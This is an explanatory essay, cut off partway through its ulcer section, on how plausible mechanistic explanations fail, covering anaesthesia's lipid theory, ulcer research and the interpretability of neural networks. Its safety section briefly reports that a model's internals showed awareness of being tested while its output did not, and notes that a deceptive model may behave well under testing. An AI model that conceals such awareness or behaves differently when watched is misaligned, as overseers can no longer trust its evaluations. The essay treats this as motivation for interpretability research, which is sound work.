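# How often confident mechanistic explanations turn out wrong, and what this means for interpretability

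## What a mechanistic explanation claims, and how it can be wrong

A mechanistic explanation describes which parts of a system produce an effect and how. Pharmacologists use such explanations for drugs, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the insides of neural networks, use them for the behaviour of language models. Some of these explanations worked well for a long time and then turned out to be wrong. The theory that general anaesthetics act on fat, for instance, predicted their strength for decades before the evidence contradicted it.

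Thirty years of correct predictions are weaker evidence that an explanation is true than one might think. An explanation makes several claims at once, and a correct prediction usually tests only some of them. A quite different explanation may also have predicted the same things.

### From a drug to its effect

*An Introduction to Mechanisms* (Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde, 2018) describes one important kind of mechanism as parts and activities whose organisation makes them responsible for some phenomenon. Its simplest example is a drug and a receptor, which is a protein that changes what a cell does when the right molecule attaches to it. The drug and the receptor are the parts, attaching and triggering are the activities, and the phenomenon is whatever the patient then experiences.

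A drug target is the molecule that, according to the explanation, a drug acts on to produce its effect. Most targets are proteins, such as receptors, enzymes (which speed up chemical reactions) or ion channels (which let charged particles into and out of cells). A pathway is the series of chemical events, each setting off the next, that connects the target to the patient's recovery. In hay fever, for example, pollen makes cells in the nose release histamine, which attaches to receptors on nearby nerves and blood vessels and makes the nose itch and swell. An antihistamine eases these symptoms by occupying the receptors so that histamine cannot act on them.

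Each link in that chain is a separate claim. A chemist can show in a test tube that a drug attaches to its supposed target, and a doctor can show that patients improve. Both findings can be right even if the first doesn't cause the second, because the drug may help patients by acting on some other molecule.

### From an input to an output

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one input to the next. The network also computes numbers along the way, called activations, which differ for every input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers therefore have to discover the mechanism afterwards, as biologists do.

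The smallest unit is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes on one number. Most language models also contain attention heads. Text enters such a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, drawing more heavily on some than on others. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the example of a model that continues "ABABA" with "B". Some heads find an earlier "A", and others working with them pick out the token that came after it. The model's output is a probability for each possible next token.

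A circuit is a subset of the network's components that a researcher claims carries out a particular task. A feature is a direction or unit in the network's activity that a researcher claims stands for a concept. A direction is a fixed combination of many neurons' activity. Researchers first looked for concepts in single neurons and found a few, but many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, and directions often match concepts more cleanly. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the literature also uses "feature" for the thing in the world, such as the colour red or the Golden Gate Bridge. Mixing the two meanings obscures whether the direction stands for the thing it is named after.

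Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes a short chain of this kind in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin".

Researchers test such chains mainly by interfering with them. Ablation means removing a component, or replacing its output, to see what changes. If the model no longer answers "Austin", the component mattered. Activation patching means copying internal activity from one run of the network into another to see which parts carry an effect. A researcher might run the model on the Dallas question and on the same question about Oakland, then repeat the Dallas run with one component's activity copied from the Oakland run. If the answer switches from Austin to Sacramento, that component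 carries something that distinguishes the two cases. Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic only if it deals with the model's internals and backs its causal claims by intervening on them.

### Four kinds of failure

A mechanistic explanation can be wrong about which parts are involved, what a part does, or how the parts work together. It can also be right about all of these but leave something out. People call each of these errors "wrong", but they differ a good deal in their consequences and in what it takes to detect them.

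The simplest way for a mechanistic explanation to be wrong is to name the wrong component. An office worker notices that the lights come on whenever she opens the door and concludes that there is a switch in the hinge. Her prediction holds every morning for years, but a motion sensor in the ceiling controls the lights. She would discover this only if she opened the door from outside the sensor's range, perhaps with a broom. Researchers can make the same mistake about neural networks, even when they intervene on them. *Position* (2026), which calls on researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims, cites a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues as evidence that the direction a researcher patches may not be the one the behaviour depends on. Finding information in a component is even weaker evidence that the behaviour depends on it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic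 of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a parallel from human vision. Scientists can read the category of a seen object from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will classify the object.

In other cases an explanation identifies the right component but is wrong about what it does. A man believes that the salt in his dishwasher scours the plates. When he forgets to refill it, the glasses come out cloudy, as he expects. But the salt keeps the machine's water softener working, and the cloudiness is limescale. In a town with soft water, he could leave the salt out and the glasses would stay clear. Running the machine without salt showed him that salt matters, but not what it does. Hu and colleagues make this distinction between causal relevance and causal role, and illustrate it with the zebra finch, a songbird. Briefly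 silencing one region of the bird's brain disrupts its song at once, while permanent damage to the same region causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing also disrupts circuits downstream, so its effect exaggerates what the region itself contributes. Ablating an attention head in a network can instead understate the head's normal contribution, because later components partly compensate for its absence.

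A third sort of explanation describes a local effect correctly but the whole mechanism incorrectly. For example, a shopkeeper hangs a bell on the door and thefts fall. The noise brings an assistant out of the back room, and thieves leave when they see the assistant, but the shopkeeper thinks the noise itself frightens them. Inspecting the bell would not expose this error, because the shopkeeper is right that it rings whenever somebody comes in. The shopkeeper could find the error by leaving the bell up on a day when the back room is empty and checking whether thefts rise.

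Finally, an explanation can be true but incomplete. A family says that the radiator keeps the living room warm, and it does. But the afternoon sun and the heated flat below also warm the room, so when the radiator breaks, the temperature drops by two degrees instead of the ten that the family feared. Barez and colleagues regard this as common in mechanistic work on networks, where an analysis finds a real causal path without showing whether there are others. The heads that complete "ABABA" are an example. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that a full account would also have to cover how the model recognises a repeating pattern, and how it gets from attending to the right place to predicting "B". *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) adds that a circuit that gives the correct answer on an input where the whole model gets it wrong omits whatever caused the error, so it cannot help anyone diagnose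 it.

For many scientific purposes, incompleteness is the mildest of these faults, but it becomes serious when someone needs to know that something is absent. For example, developers who believe they have removed a behaviour from a model need to know that the model doesn't have another mechanism that produces it.

### Predicting, controlling and explaining

People often take success at one of these three activities as success at another. A person who had never heard of gravity could use the rhythm of past tides to compile a fair tide table that predicts high water years ahead. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) uses the philosopher Carl Craver's terms for this distinction. A phenomenal model describes and predicts a phenomenon, while an explanatory model also specifies what produces it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) holds that deep scientific understanding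 requires successful prediction, but that prediction alone is not enough.

Control is easier to mistake for a mechanistic explanation, because it involves changing the system. Amodei describes how Anthropic amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in one of its models, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This shows that amplifying the feature enough can push the model's output towards the bridge, but not what the feature contributes in an ordinary conversation. Barez and colleagues therefore treat "this intervention changes the behaviour" as a much weaker claim than "this is the mechanism of the behaviour".

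A mechanistic explanation should give at least some control over a result, because someone who knows which parts are responsible has some idea of how to change it. Williams and colleagues count this among the chief virtues of such explanations. But Barez and colleagues note that even a mechanism that researchers have identified and confirmed by intervention does not guarantee reliable control, and that an intervention that works in one model or setting may not work in another.

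The most harmful mistakes come from using an unchecked explanation to try to control something. Parkkinen and colleagues recall the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which rested on the plausible idea that babies on their backs could choke on vomit. Clinical comparisons later showed that the advice had led to tens of thousands of avoidable deaths. Critics of mechanistic reasoning in medicine cite this case as a reason to ignore mechanisms altogether. Parkkinen and colleagues reply that many such cases involved a compelling story but hardly any evidence about the mechanism, and that the remedy is to examine evidence about mechanisms openly. This seems right as far as it goes, but it does little to help people who mistake a compelling story for evidence.

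### Rival explanations and discriminating tests

The hinge and the motion sensor are rival explanations, which are different mechanisms that both predict the observations made so far. Opening the door with a broom is a discriminating test, an experiment for which rival explanations predict different results.

A little probability theory shows why the length of a successful record can mislead. For two explanations, A and B, the rule for revising one's confidence is:

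odds of A against B after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)

If explanations A and B predict an observation equally well, the likelihood ratio is one and the odds between them don't change. The same is true after a thousand such observations, or thirty years of them. A single result that is nine times as probable under A as under B turns even odds into nine to one in favor of A. The long record is still evidence against every explanation that would have predicted something else.

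In neural networks, several explanations usually still fit the evidence. Williams and colleagues note that many different algorithms can perform the same task, and one patching result can fit more than one of them. For example, the component that changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento might encode the state, California, or the name of the capital itself. To test which, a researcher could copy the same activity into a run that asks for the largest city in the state containing Dallas. The answer should change to Los Angeles if the component encodes the state, but there is no reason to expect that if it encodes the capital's name.

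Hu and colleagues describe one such test, a 2016 experiment by Li and colleagues on mice that had to hold a planned movement in mind briefly. Activity in a planning area on both sides of the brain predicted the movement. Each side might have sustained its own activity, the two might have kept duplicate copies, or each might have depended on the other. Recordings alone would have fitted all three accounts, but the experimenters also silenced the area briefly. When they silenced one side, its activity was disturbed and then quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. It appears that either side can hold the plan and that the connection between them lets one restore the other.

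Sometimes no available experiment can distinguish between rival explanations. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence, together with stated assumptions, singles it out. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) consider identifiability critical to understanding why the field is prone to false discoveries.

### Judging a model's safety from its internals

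This matters beyond specialists because some developers plan to rely on explanations of networks. Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" of advanced models, a checkup with a high probability of revealing tendencies to deceive or to seek power, along with many other flaws. His essay gives Anthropic's goal for 2027 as "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". The argument for looking inside is strong, because a model that deceives people may also behave well whenever they test it. Barez and colleagues add that two models with identical behaviour can compute it in radically different ways, one sound and one brittle.

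*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to turn a model's activations into readable text. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's internal activity reflected that it was being tested, but its written output showed no sign of this. The researchers then checked these findings with independent methods.

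In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving particular safety problems directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason Lindsey gives is that interpretability is increasingly needed, because people who read only a model's text will catch fewer problems as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports that most successes so far come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and Barez and colleagues say the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer is largely untested.

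A safety audit also relies unusually heavily on the explanation being right. Auditors examine a model's internals because its good behaviour might be misleading, so they can't use that behaviour to catch a mistake in the explanation.

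## General anaesthetics and the theory that they act on fat

A general anaesthetic makes a patient unconscious for surgery and wears off once the drug leaves the brain. Doctors have used ether this way since the 1840s. Chloroform, nitrous oxide (laughing gas), several alcohols and xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything, have the same effect but little else in common. A typical drug has a shape that fits its target, and it is hard to imagine one receptor that fits both a bulky ether and a single atom of xenon.

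Hans Horst Meyer, a German pharmacologist, and Charles Ernest Overton, a British biologist, independently reported in 1899 and 1901 that the more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the smaller the dose needed to anaesthetise an animal. This suggested that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fat of brain cells. That was the leading explanation for most of the twentieth century, but it is probably wrong about where most of these drugs act.

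### The olive oil rule

Anaesthetists measure the strength of an inhaled drug by its minimum alveolar concentration, or MAC. This is the concentration in the lungs at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon makes an incision, so a low MAC means a strong drug. The oil/gas partition coefficient measures solubility. It is the ratio of the drug's concentration in olive oil to its concentration in the gas above the oil, once the two have settled. According to the Meyer-Overton rule, multiplying these quantities gives roughly the same number for every anaesthetic:

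MAC × oil/gas partition coefficient ≈ constant

Standard values for five drugs, with MAC as a percentage of one atmosphere, show how well this works.

| Drug | MAC (%) | Oil/gas coefficient | Product (atmospheres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methoxyflurane | 0.16 | 970 | 1.6 |
| Halothane | 0.75 | 224 | 1.7 |
| Isoflurane | 1.2 | 91 | 1.1 |
| Desflurane | 6.0 | 19 | 1.1 |
| Nitrous oxide | 104 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

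Multiplying a drug's anaesthetic dose by its solubility in oil gives a measure of how much of the drug has dissolved in the oil at that dose. The largest product is only about one and a half times the smallest, even though methoxyflurane is 650 times as potent as nitrous oxide. The rule therefore means that anaesthesia sets in when each litre of oil holds somewhat more than a litre of vapour, whichever vapour is used.

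The rule holds over a wide range of potencies. Vadakkan (2015), in *A pressure-reversible cellular mechanism of general anesthetics*, cites a correlation of 0.997 between potency and solubility in olive oil, where 1 would be perfect, and potencies that span a factor of 100,000. The correlation makes the rule look slightly more accurate than it is, because researchers usually compare potencies on a logarithmic scale, where moderate errors look small beside such a range. If the potencies were spread evenly across that scale, a correlation of 0.997 would still leave a typical error of about 30 per cent. That is still remarkably accurate for predicting the strength of a new anaesthetic from its solubility in olive oil alone.

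The rule also works fairly well for gases that few people would expect to be drugs. Tong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Developments in the Study of Inert Gas Biological Effects*, report that xenon is about 100 times as soluble in fat as helium. Xenon anaesthetises people at about 70 per cent of an atmosphere, so the rule predicts that helium should do so at around 70 atmospheres. Tong and colleagues give a figure of 189, nearly three times the prediction, but the rule correctly predicts that helium needs very high pressure. Nitrogen, which lies between the two, begins to dull divers' senses at a depth of about 30 metres and can make them unconscious at around 100.

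### From olive oil to the cell membrane

Cell membranes, like olive oil, are made largely of fatty molecules called lipids. In a membrane, the lipids form a sheet two molecules thick, which holds ion channels and other proteins that nerve cells need to send signals. *The Molecular Mechanisms of Anesthetic Action* (Bertaccini, 2010) describes how researchers inferred from the correlation that anaesthetics must act by altering the properties of the membrane. Meyer and Overton's measurements had not shown where or how anaesthetics act.

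Later researchers proposed several ways dissolved anaesthetic might disturb a membrane. According to the critical volume hypothesis, the drug makes the oily middle of the membrane swell, and anaesthesia begins when the swelling reaches a certain size. Experiments on red blood cells confirmed that anaesthetics expand membranes. Other researchers thought that the drug loosens the orderly packing of the lipids. The review *General Anesthetics* describes further versions that involve the membrane's thickness, its elasticity or the way its lipids separate into patches.

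The swelling version of the theory predicted that high pressure would reverse the membrane's expansion and wake the animal, and Vadakkan cites many experiments in which pressure did wake animals. But pressure also excites the nervous system. An anaesthesia textbook distributed by Skyscape concludes that this excitation probably counteracts the anaesthetic without undoing its action at the original site, much as strong coffee may rouse someone who has taken a sleeping pill.

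Bertaccini notes that most of the experiments that found changes in membranes used far more anaesthetic than any patient receives. The theory also has trouble with temperature. Warming a membrane expands and loosens it, so on this theory a warm animal should need less anaesthetic, but Tong and colleagues point out that MAC rises with temperature. This counts against the theory, though perhaps not by much, because gases dissolve less well in warm oil, which may explain some of the rise.

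### A firefly enzyme with no fat in it

In the 1970s Nicholas Franks and William Lieb, working together in London, used X-rays and neutron beams to examine lipid membranes and found that clinical doses of anaesthetic barely changed the membranes' structure. In 1978 they suggested that the drugs act on proteins instead. They then had to explain why the dose follows solubility in oil so closely if the drugs don't act on anything like oil.

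Franks and Lieb (1984), in *Do general anaesthetics act by competitive binding to specific receptors?*, answered this with firefly luciferase, the enzyme that makes a firefly glow. Luciferase gives off light as it acts on a small molecule called luciferin, so researchers can track its activity by measuring brightness. It dissolves in water and works without a membrane. Franks and Lieb purified it, so the test tube contained no lipid for an anaesthetic to dissolve in.

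They then added anaesthetics and measured the concentration of each that halved the enzyme's activity. They tested inhaled drugs such as halothane, methoxyflurane and chloroform, along with alcohols, ketones, ethers and alkanes (simple chains of carbon and hydrogen). These concentrations were essentially the same as those that anaesthetise animals, over a 100,000-fold range of potency. The correlation that people had taken as evidence that anaesthetics act on fat could therefore be reproduced with a single protein.

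Franks and Lieb also found that the drugs inhibit the enzyme by occupying the place where luciferin would attach, as an antihistamine does on a histamine receptor, and that adding more luciferin overcomes the block. The site had room for one large anaesthetic molecule or more than one small one, which suggests a pocket of limited size. In 1998 Franks and other researchers used X-rays to determine the structure of luciferase with an anaesthetic molecule in the luciferin pocket.

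The luciferase experiment showed that a protein could produce the correlation, and one suitable protein was enough to show this. It did not identify the target in the brain, since people have no luciferase. Most proteins would not have given the same result. Franks and Lieb acknowledged that ordinary anaesthetic doses leave most proteins unaffected, and that some proteins respond only to certain anaesthetics. *The Location and Nature of General Anesthetic Binding Sites* gives luciferase's unusually broad response as a reason for using it as a model.

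### Why a greasy pocket obeys the same rule

The explanation is mostly that oily molecules dissolve poorly in water, because water molecules attract one another more strongly than they attract oil. An anaesthetic molecule therefore tends to move out of the water around a cell and into any oily place that has room for it, such as a membrane or an oily hollow in a protein.

Suppose that C is the concentration of the drug in the water around the cell, and K is the ratio of its concentration in oil to its concentration in water. On the lipid theory, anaesthesia begins when the concentration in the membrane, which is roughly K × C, reaches some fixed level. The dose therefore obeys

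C × K ≈ constant

According to the protein theory, anaesthesia begins when the drug fills a certain fraction of the pockets, such as half. How readily the drug enters a pocket depends on the energy released when it moves there from water. If the pocket is about as oily as olive oil, this energy differs from the energy released on entering oil by an amount that hardly varies between drugs. A drug that enters oil ten times as readily as another therefore enters the pocket ten times as readily, and a tenth of the dose fills half the pockets. The protein theory thus gives the same equation as the fat theory, with a different constant.

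Ueda and Matsuki (2000) point out in *Centennial for the Meyer-Overton rule* that the correlation means the site of action has physical properties similar to those of olive oil, which does not discriminate between lipids and proteins. The correlation is therefore about as likely under one theory as under the other. Meyer and Overton had learned something true about the site's properties, but their successors mistakenly thought this identified the site.

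Darwish, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Inhaled Anesthetics*, note that potency correlates about as well with solubility in solvents whose molecules have both an oily part and a part that attracts water as it does with solubility in oil. Bertaccini likewise describes anaesthetic pockets in proteins as partly oily and partly watery. Membranes also have watery surfaces, however, so this doesn't rule them out as the site where anaesthetics act.

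### Telling fat from protein

Some anaesthetics come in two forms that are mirror images. The two forms dissolve equally well in oil, so on the simplest lipid theory they should be equally potent. A protein pocket may fit one form better than the other, as a glove fits only one hand. Zuo (2012), in *Are volatile anesthetics neuroprotective or neurotoxic?*, cites unequal potency in mirror-image anaesthetics as evidence against the lipid theory. Membrane lipids also have a handedness, so they could have absorbed one form better than the other, but the two forms dissolve equally well in lipid membranes too. The evidence is weaker for inhaled drugs than for some injected ones. Darwish and colleagues report that one form of isoflurane, and of three similar drugs, acts more strongly on receptors than its mirror image, but that the difference is smaller in whole animals than in laboratory preparations.

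The theory implies that every sufficiently oily substance that reaches the brain should anaesthetise, but Bertaccini describes work by Koblin and Eger on compounds of carbon with fluorine and other halogens that break this rule. Some are much weaker than their solubility in fat predicts, and others, called nonimmobilizers, do not immobilise animals at all. Among the weak ones, potency rises with solubility in water.

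In *Breaking the Meyer-Overton Rule*, the chemist Robert Cantor suggests how the lipid theory could accommodate these exceptions. A dissolved drug may change how hard the membrane presses sideways on its proteins at different depths. Two drugs could then reach the same concentration in the membrane and have different effects, because their molecules differ in stiffness or in how much they gather at the membrane's surface. The nonimmobilizers therefore refute the claim that only the amount of dissolved drug matters, but they don't rule out a more complicated membrane mechanism. The simple correlation is no longer a striking success for that more complicated theory, though, because the theory predicts exceptions.

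In a series of alcohols, each extra carbon atom makes the molecule oilier and more potent, until the potency suddenly disappears at around a dozen carbons. Other series of compounds have such a cutoff at quite different lengths. A pocket of fixed size explains this easily, because a molecule that is too long will not fit. Luciferase has cutoffs that closely match those in animals, and the dimensions of its pocket account for the differences between the series. Supporters of the lipid theory could explain the cutoffs only by adding to the theory. Researchers had known about the cutoff since the 1930s, half a century before the luciferase experiments, and it might have raised doubts about the lipid theory, but it remained an unsolved puzzle within it.

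The most direct experiment, which Bertaccini recounts, permanently attached an anaesthetic to a protein. Researchers had already found that changing one amino acid in the glycine receptor, an ion channel that quietens nerve cells, altered its response to anaesthetics. Mascia and colleagues replaced that amino acid with one that can bond chemically with the anaesthetic propanethiol. Propanethiol ordinarily strengthened the receptor's response, and the effect ended when the drug was washed away. Once the drug had bonded to the receptor, the strengthening continued after washing had removed all the unbound drug, including any in the fatty membrane. For this drug and this receptor, fat was not needed to explain the effect.

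### Mice with one altered receptor

Even if anaesthetics bind to proteins, they might put animals to sleep in some other way. To test this, geneticists altered a suspected target protein in living mice. The GABA-A receptor is an ion channel that responds to GABA, the brain's main inhibitory messenger, by letting chloride into nerve cells, which makes them less likely to fire. Many anaesthetics strengthen this response. Jurd and colleagues bred mice with one amino acid changed, at position 265 of the receptor's beta-3 subunit. The change doesn't affect the membrane's lipids, so the theory that anaesthetics act on lipids gives no reason to expect these mice to respond differently to the drugs.

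Bertaccini describes these mice as completely insensitive to etomidate and propofol, two injected anaesthetics, which is a little too strong. According to the introduction to *Isoflurane Potentiation of GABAA Receptors Is Reduced but Not Eliminated*, receptors containing beta-3 account for the loss of the righting reflex (an animal's tendency to turn over when laid on its back) and the failure to withdraw a pinched foot, while sedation depends on a different component, beta-2. In *Changes in Memory, Sedation, and Receptor Kinetics*, etomidate strongly sedated normal mice but had little effect on mice with the equivalent change in beta-2. In *Mapping the contribution of β3-containing GABAA receptors*, propofol's effect on memory did not appear to depend on beta-3 at all. So even a drug with a well-established target seems to produce its various effects through different versions of that target.

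The results are much less clear for inhaled anaesthetics, the main subject of the olive oil rule. Mice with the beta-3 change only partly resist being immobilised by isoflurane, and the drug impairs their memory as much as it does in normal mice. Researchers took this to mean that GABA-A receptors contribute only modestly to isoflurane's effects. But *Isoflurane Potentiation of GABAA Receptors Is Reduced but Not Eliminated* shows that isoflurane still strengthens the response of the altered receptors, though less than normal, so the mice's partial resistance may understate how much the receptor matters.

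Other anaesthetics seem to work mainly through different proteins. Zuo reports that ketamine acts chiefly by blocking the NMDA receptor, which excites nerve cells, and that removing part of this receptor makes nitrous oxide much less potent in mice. The assumption that one mechanism must explain every anaesthetic, which came largely from the olive oil rule, now looks doubtful too.

Franks and Lieb were themselves partly wrong about the mechanism. In 1984 they suggested that anaesthetics compete with the body's own messengers for binding sites on receptors, as they compete with luciferin for its site on luciferase. But anaesthetics bind elsewhere on the GABA-A and glycine receptors and strengthen the messenger's effect. The luciferase experiment was good evidence that a protein could be the target, but a poor guide to how the drugs act on it.

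### A slow change of mind, and a partial return to lipids

Supporters of the lipid theory attacked the protein proposal when it appeared, and it began to win acceptance only after nearly a decade. By the late 1990s most researchers took it for granted, although the strongest evidence from living animals came only in 2003, when Jurd and colleagues reported their results. In 2000, Ueda and Matsuki called the new dominance of protein theories a backlash against almost a century of lipid theories.

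In 2020 Richard Lerner, Scott Hansen and colleagues at Scripps Research revived the idea that anaesthetics act on lipids, but proposed that the lipids then affect a protein. In their account, an anaesthetic loosens tight clusters of lipids in the cell membrane that hold an enzyme called phospholipase D2. The enzyme moves to another part of the membrane, where it produces a lipid that opens a potassium channel called TREK-1. Potassium then leaves the nerve cell, which makes the cell less likely to fire.

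The experiments tested several of these links. When the researchers gave cells a disabled form of the enzyme, anaesthetics no longer produced the usual current through TREK-1. Bringing the enzyme to a related channel, normally insensitive to anaesthetics, made that channel respond to them. Fruit flies without the enzyme needed twice as much exposure to show the same effect. Neuroscience News published the Scripps Research press release on the findings as *Anesthesia’s effect on consciousness solved, settling century-old scientific debate*. But every fly eventually lost consciousness, and the researchers concluded that the enzyme helps to set the threshold and is not the only pathway.

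A rival account of the same channel appeared within months. Wague, Joseph and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanistic insights into volatile anesthetic modulation of K2P channels*, used a version of isoflurane that bonds to whatever it is touching when light shines on it. It attached to TREK-1 at two places, and adding a large excess of ordinary isoflurane protected one of them, which suggests isoflurane normally binds there. Changing the channel at that place nearly abolished its response to the drug. But the change also held the channel open and made it insensitive to heat, so the result is hard to interpret on its own. Wague and colleagues therefore made other changes nearby, which reduced the response to anaesthetics without otherwise disturbing the channel. Both accounts may be right, since a drug could attach to the channel and also release the enzyme.

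TREK-1's importance for anaesthesia is less certain. *Role of TREK-1 in Health and Disease* describes an earlier finding that mice without the channel were less sensitive to several inhaled anaesthetics. *TREK-1 and TREK-2 knockout mice are not resistant to halothane* (2023) did not reproduce that finding. The MAC of halothane was 1.30 per cent in normal mice and 1.27 per cent in each of two strains without TREK-1, and the values for isoflurane were just as close. Removing the related channel TREK-2 as well made no difference.

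Isoflurane still produced its usual current in nerve cells from these mice, but a drug that blocks TREK channels no longer blocked that current. Other channels may therefore take over when an animal grows up without TREK. The results cannot show that TREK-1 is unimportant in a normal brain, but they make it hard to argue that anaesthesia depends on it. The released enzyme might still act on some other channel.

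Recent measurements have also weakened a standard objection to the lipid theory, repeated by Tong and colleagues, that clinical doses cause no detectable change in lipid membranes. *Single-Molecule and Super-Resolution Diffusion Quantification Unveils Reversible Enhancement of Lipid-Membrane Diffusivity* (Jepson, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tracked individual molecules and found that clinical concentrations make them diffuse faster, both in artificial membranes and in those of living cells. The effect was reversible and followed the potency of the anaesthetic. The match with potency does little to support a lipid mechanism, because Meyer and Overton found that more potent anaesthetics dissolve more readily in fat, so almost anything that depends on how much drug has dissolved in a membrane will follow potency. To show that the faster diffusion causes anaesthesia, someone would have to prevent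 it without affecting the proteins, or produce it without the drug.

### What was overturned

The Meyer-Overton correlation still holds for a great many compounds, and any theory of anaesthesia has to explain it. But researchers concluded from the site of action's resemblance to oil that it was the fat of the membrane, which was wrong, at least as a general account. In the previous section's terms, the lipid theory named the wrong component but was right about one property of the actual one.

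The case against the theory is strongest for etomidate and propofol, because changing one amino acid in a receptor removes much of each drug's effect. For isoflurane and the other inhaled drugs, the evidence favours proteins as the main targets, but nobody has found one protein that accounts for most of the effect. Changes in the membrane may well contribute, and the lipid theory's failure does not prove any particular protein theory.

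The error probably did patients little harm, because anaesthetists did not need the theory to choose a dose. In 1963, Edmond Eger described a way to determine MAC, a measure of how much of an inhaled drug keeps people still during surgery. Darwish and colleagues note that anaesthetists still use it to describe doses of these drugs. A drug's MAC would be the same whether the drug acted on fat or on protein.

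## Stomach acid and ulcers, serotonin and depression

The standard explanations of stomach ulcers and depression grew largely out of drugs that worked, whereas the fat theory of anaesthesia grew out of a correlation. People reasoned that if a drug that changes X relieves an illness, then X causes the illness. Drugs that reduce stomach acid heal ulcers, so doctors blamed acid. Drugs that raise the level of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, relieve some people's depression, so many doctors and most of the public came to blame a shortage of serotonin.

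A treatment can stop an illness without acting on its cause, just as turning off the water at the mains stops a drip from a tap with a worn washer. Anyone who infers the cause from such a treatment will get it wrong. Researchers have shown that this happened with ulcers, but they still disagree about depression.

### "No acid, no ulcer"

A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or of the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. The stomach makes acid to digest food, and a layer of mucus normally protects the lining from it. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) traces the maxim "no acid, no ulcer" to Karl Schwarz in 1910. The American surgeon Lester Dragstedt later showed that strong acid alone could produce ulcers. He treated patients by cutting the vagus nerve, which stimulates the stomach to make acid, and this operation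 remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s.

Many specialists thought acid was only part of the explanation. In 1950 Sullivan and McKell expressed this as a ratio, with an ulcer forming when contributing factors such as personality, emotional strain and heredity outweigh the body's resistance. They considered acid essential and did not mention bacteria.

Cimetidine, which reached patients in the 1970s, blocks the histamine receptor that prompts stomach cells to release acid. In *Cimetidine treatment of duodenal ulceration* (1978), a six-week trial with 85 patients, ulcers healed in 84 per cent of those who took the drug and 38 per cent of those who took a placebo. In *Double-blind comparison of cimetidine and placebo in the maintenance of healing* (1979), Bardhan, Saul and colleagues followed patients whose ulcers had already healed. Over six months, 4 of the 29 patients on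 cimetidine relapsed, compared with 18 of the 31 on a placebo.

The drug therefore worked well, but mostly while people were taking it. Antacids, which neutralise acid instead of reducing its production, had the same limitation. *Inhibiting the proton pump* reports that ulcers returned about as often after a course of antacids as after drugs like cimetidine. Doctors attributed the relapses to an "ulcer diathesis", an underlying tendency to ulcers that treatment did not affect, but they had not identified its cause.

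### A bacterium under the mucus

In Perth, Australia, the pathologist Robin Warren noticed curved bacteria in samples of inflamed stomach lining. He and Barry Marshall, a young doctor, then took samples from 100 patients. Marshall and Warren (1984), in *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis*, reported the bacteria in 58 of the 100 patients, including almost all those with ulcers. They could not grow the bacteria from the first 34 patients, probably because they threw the cultures away after two days. The first colonies appeared on a plate that stayed in the incubator for six days over Easter.

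Marshall and Warren suggested that the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, could explain why ulcers returned after acid treatment, and that the diathesis "may be a myth". They acknowledged that their kind of study could not prove cause and effect. The bacteria might, for instance, have settled in people whose stomachs were already inflamed and who were taking drugs to reduce their acid. Their questionnaire did not support this possibility, but it was a weak test.

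Other researchers had seen bacteria in ulcerated stomachs as early as 1875. Radomski and colleagues analysed the English-language literature from the decade before 1954 and found that researchers had already abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Its earlier supporters had blamed the wrong microbes, and nobody could replicate their results. The usual account instead credits the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer with ending this research in 1954, when he examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria, using a method unsuited to detecting spiral ones. Meanwhile, treatments aimed at acid were helping patients, which probably made another cause seem less worth looking for.

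Marshall, Goodwin and colleagues (1988), in *Prospective double-blind trial of duodenal ulcer relapse after eradication of Campylobacter pylori*, tested whether removing the bacterium would stop ulcers from returning. They randomly assigned 100 infected patients with duodenal ulcers to eight weeks of either cimetidine or a bismuth compound, with the antibiotic tinidazole or a placebo for the first ten days. Cimetidine alone cleared the bacterium in none of the patients, and bismuth with tinidazole cleared it in 70 per cent. Over the following year, ulcers came back in 21 per cent of the patients who had lost the bacterium and 84 per cent of those who still had it.

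Bismuth complicated this result because it might also protect the stomach lining directly. *Effect of ranitidine and amoxicillin plus metronidazole on the eradication of Helicobacter* (1993) describes a trial that avoided this problem by not using bismuth. The researchers gave all 104 patients ranitidine, an acid-reducing drug similar to cimetidine, and randomly chose half to also receive two antibiotics for twelve days while the other half took identical-looking placebos. Within a year, ulcers had returned in 4 of the 50 patients followed up after antibiotics and 42 of the 49 followed up after placebos.

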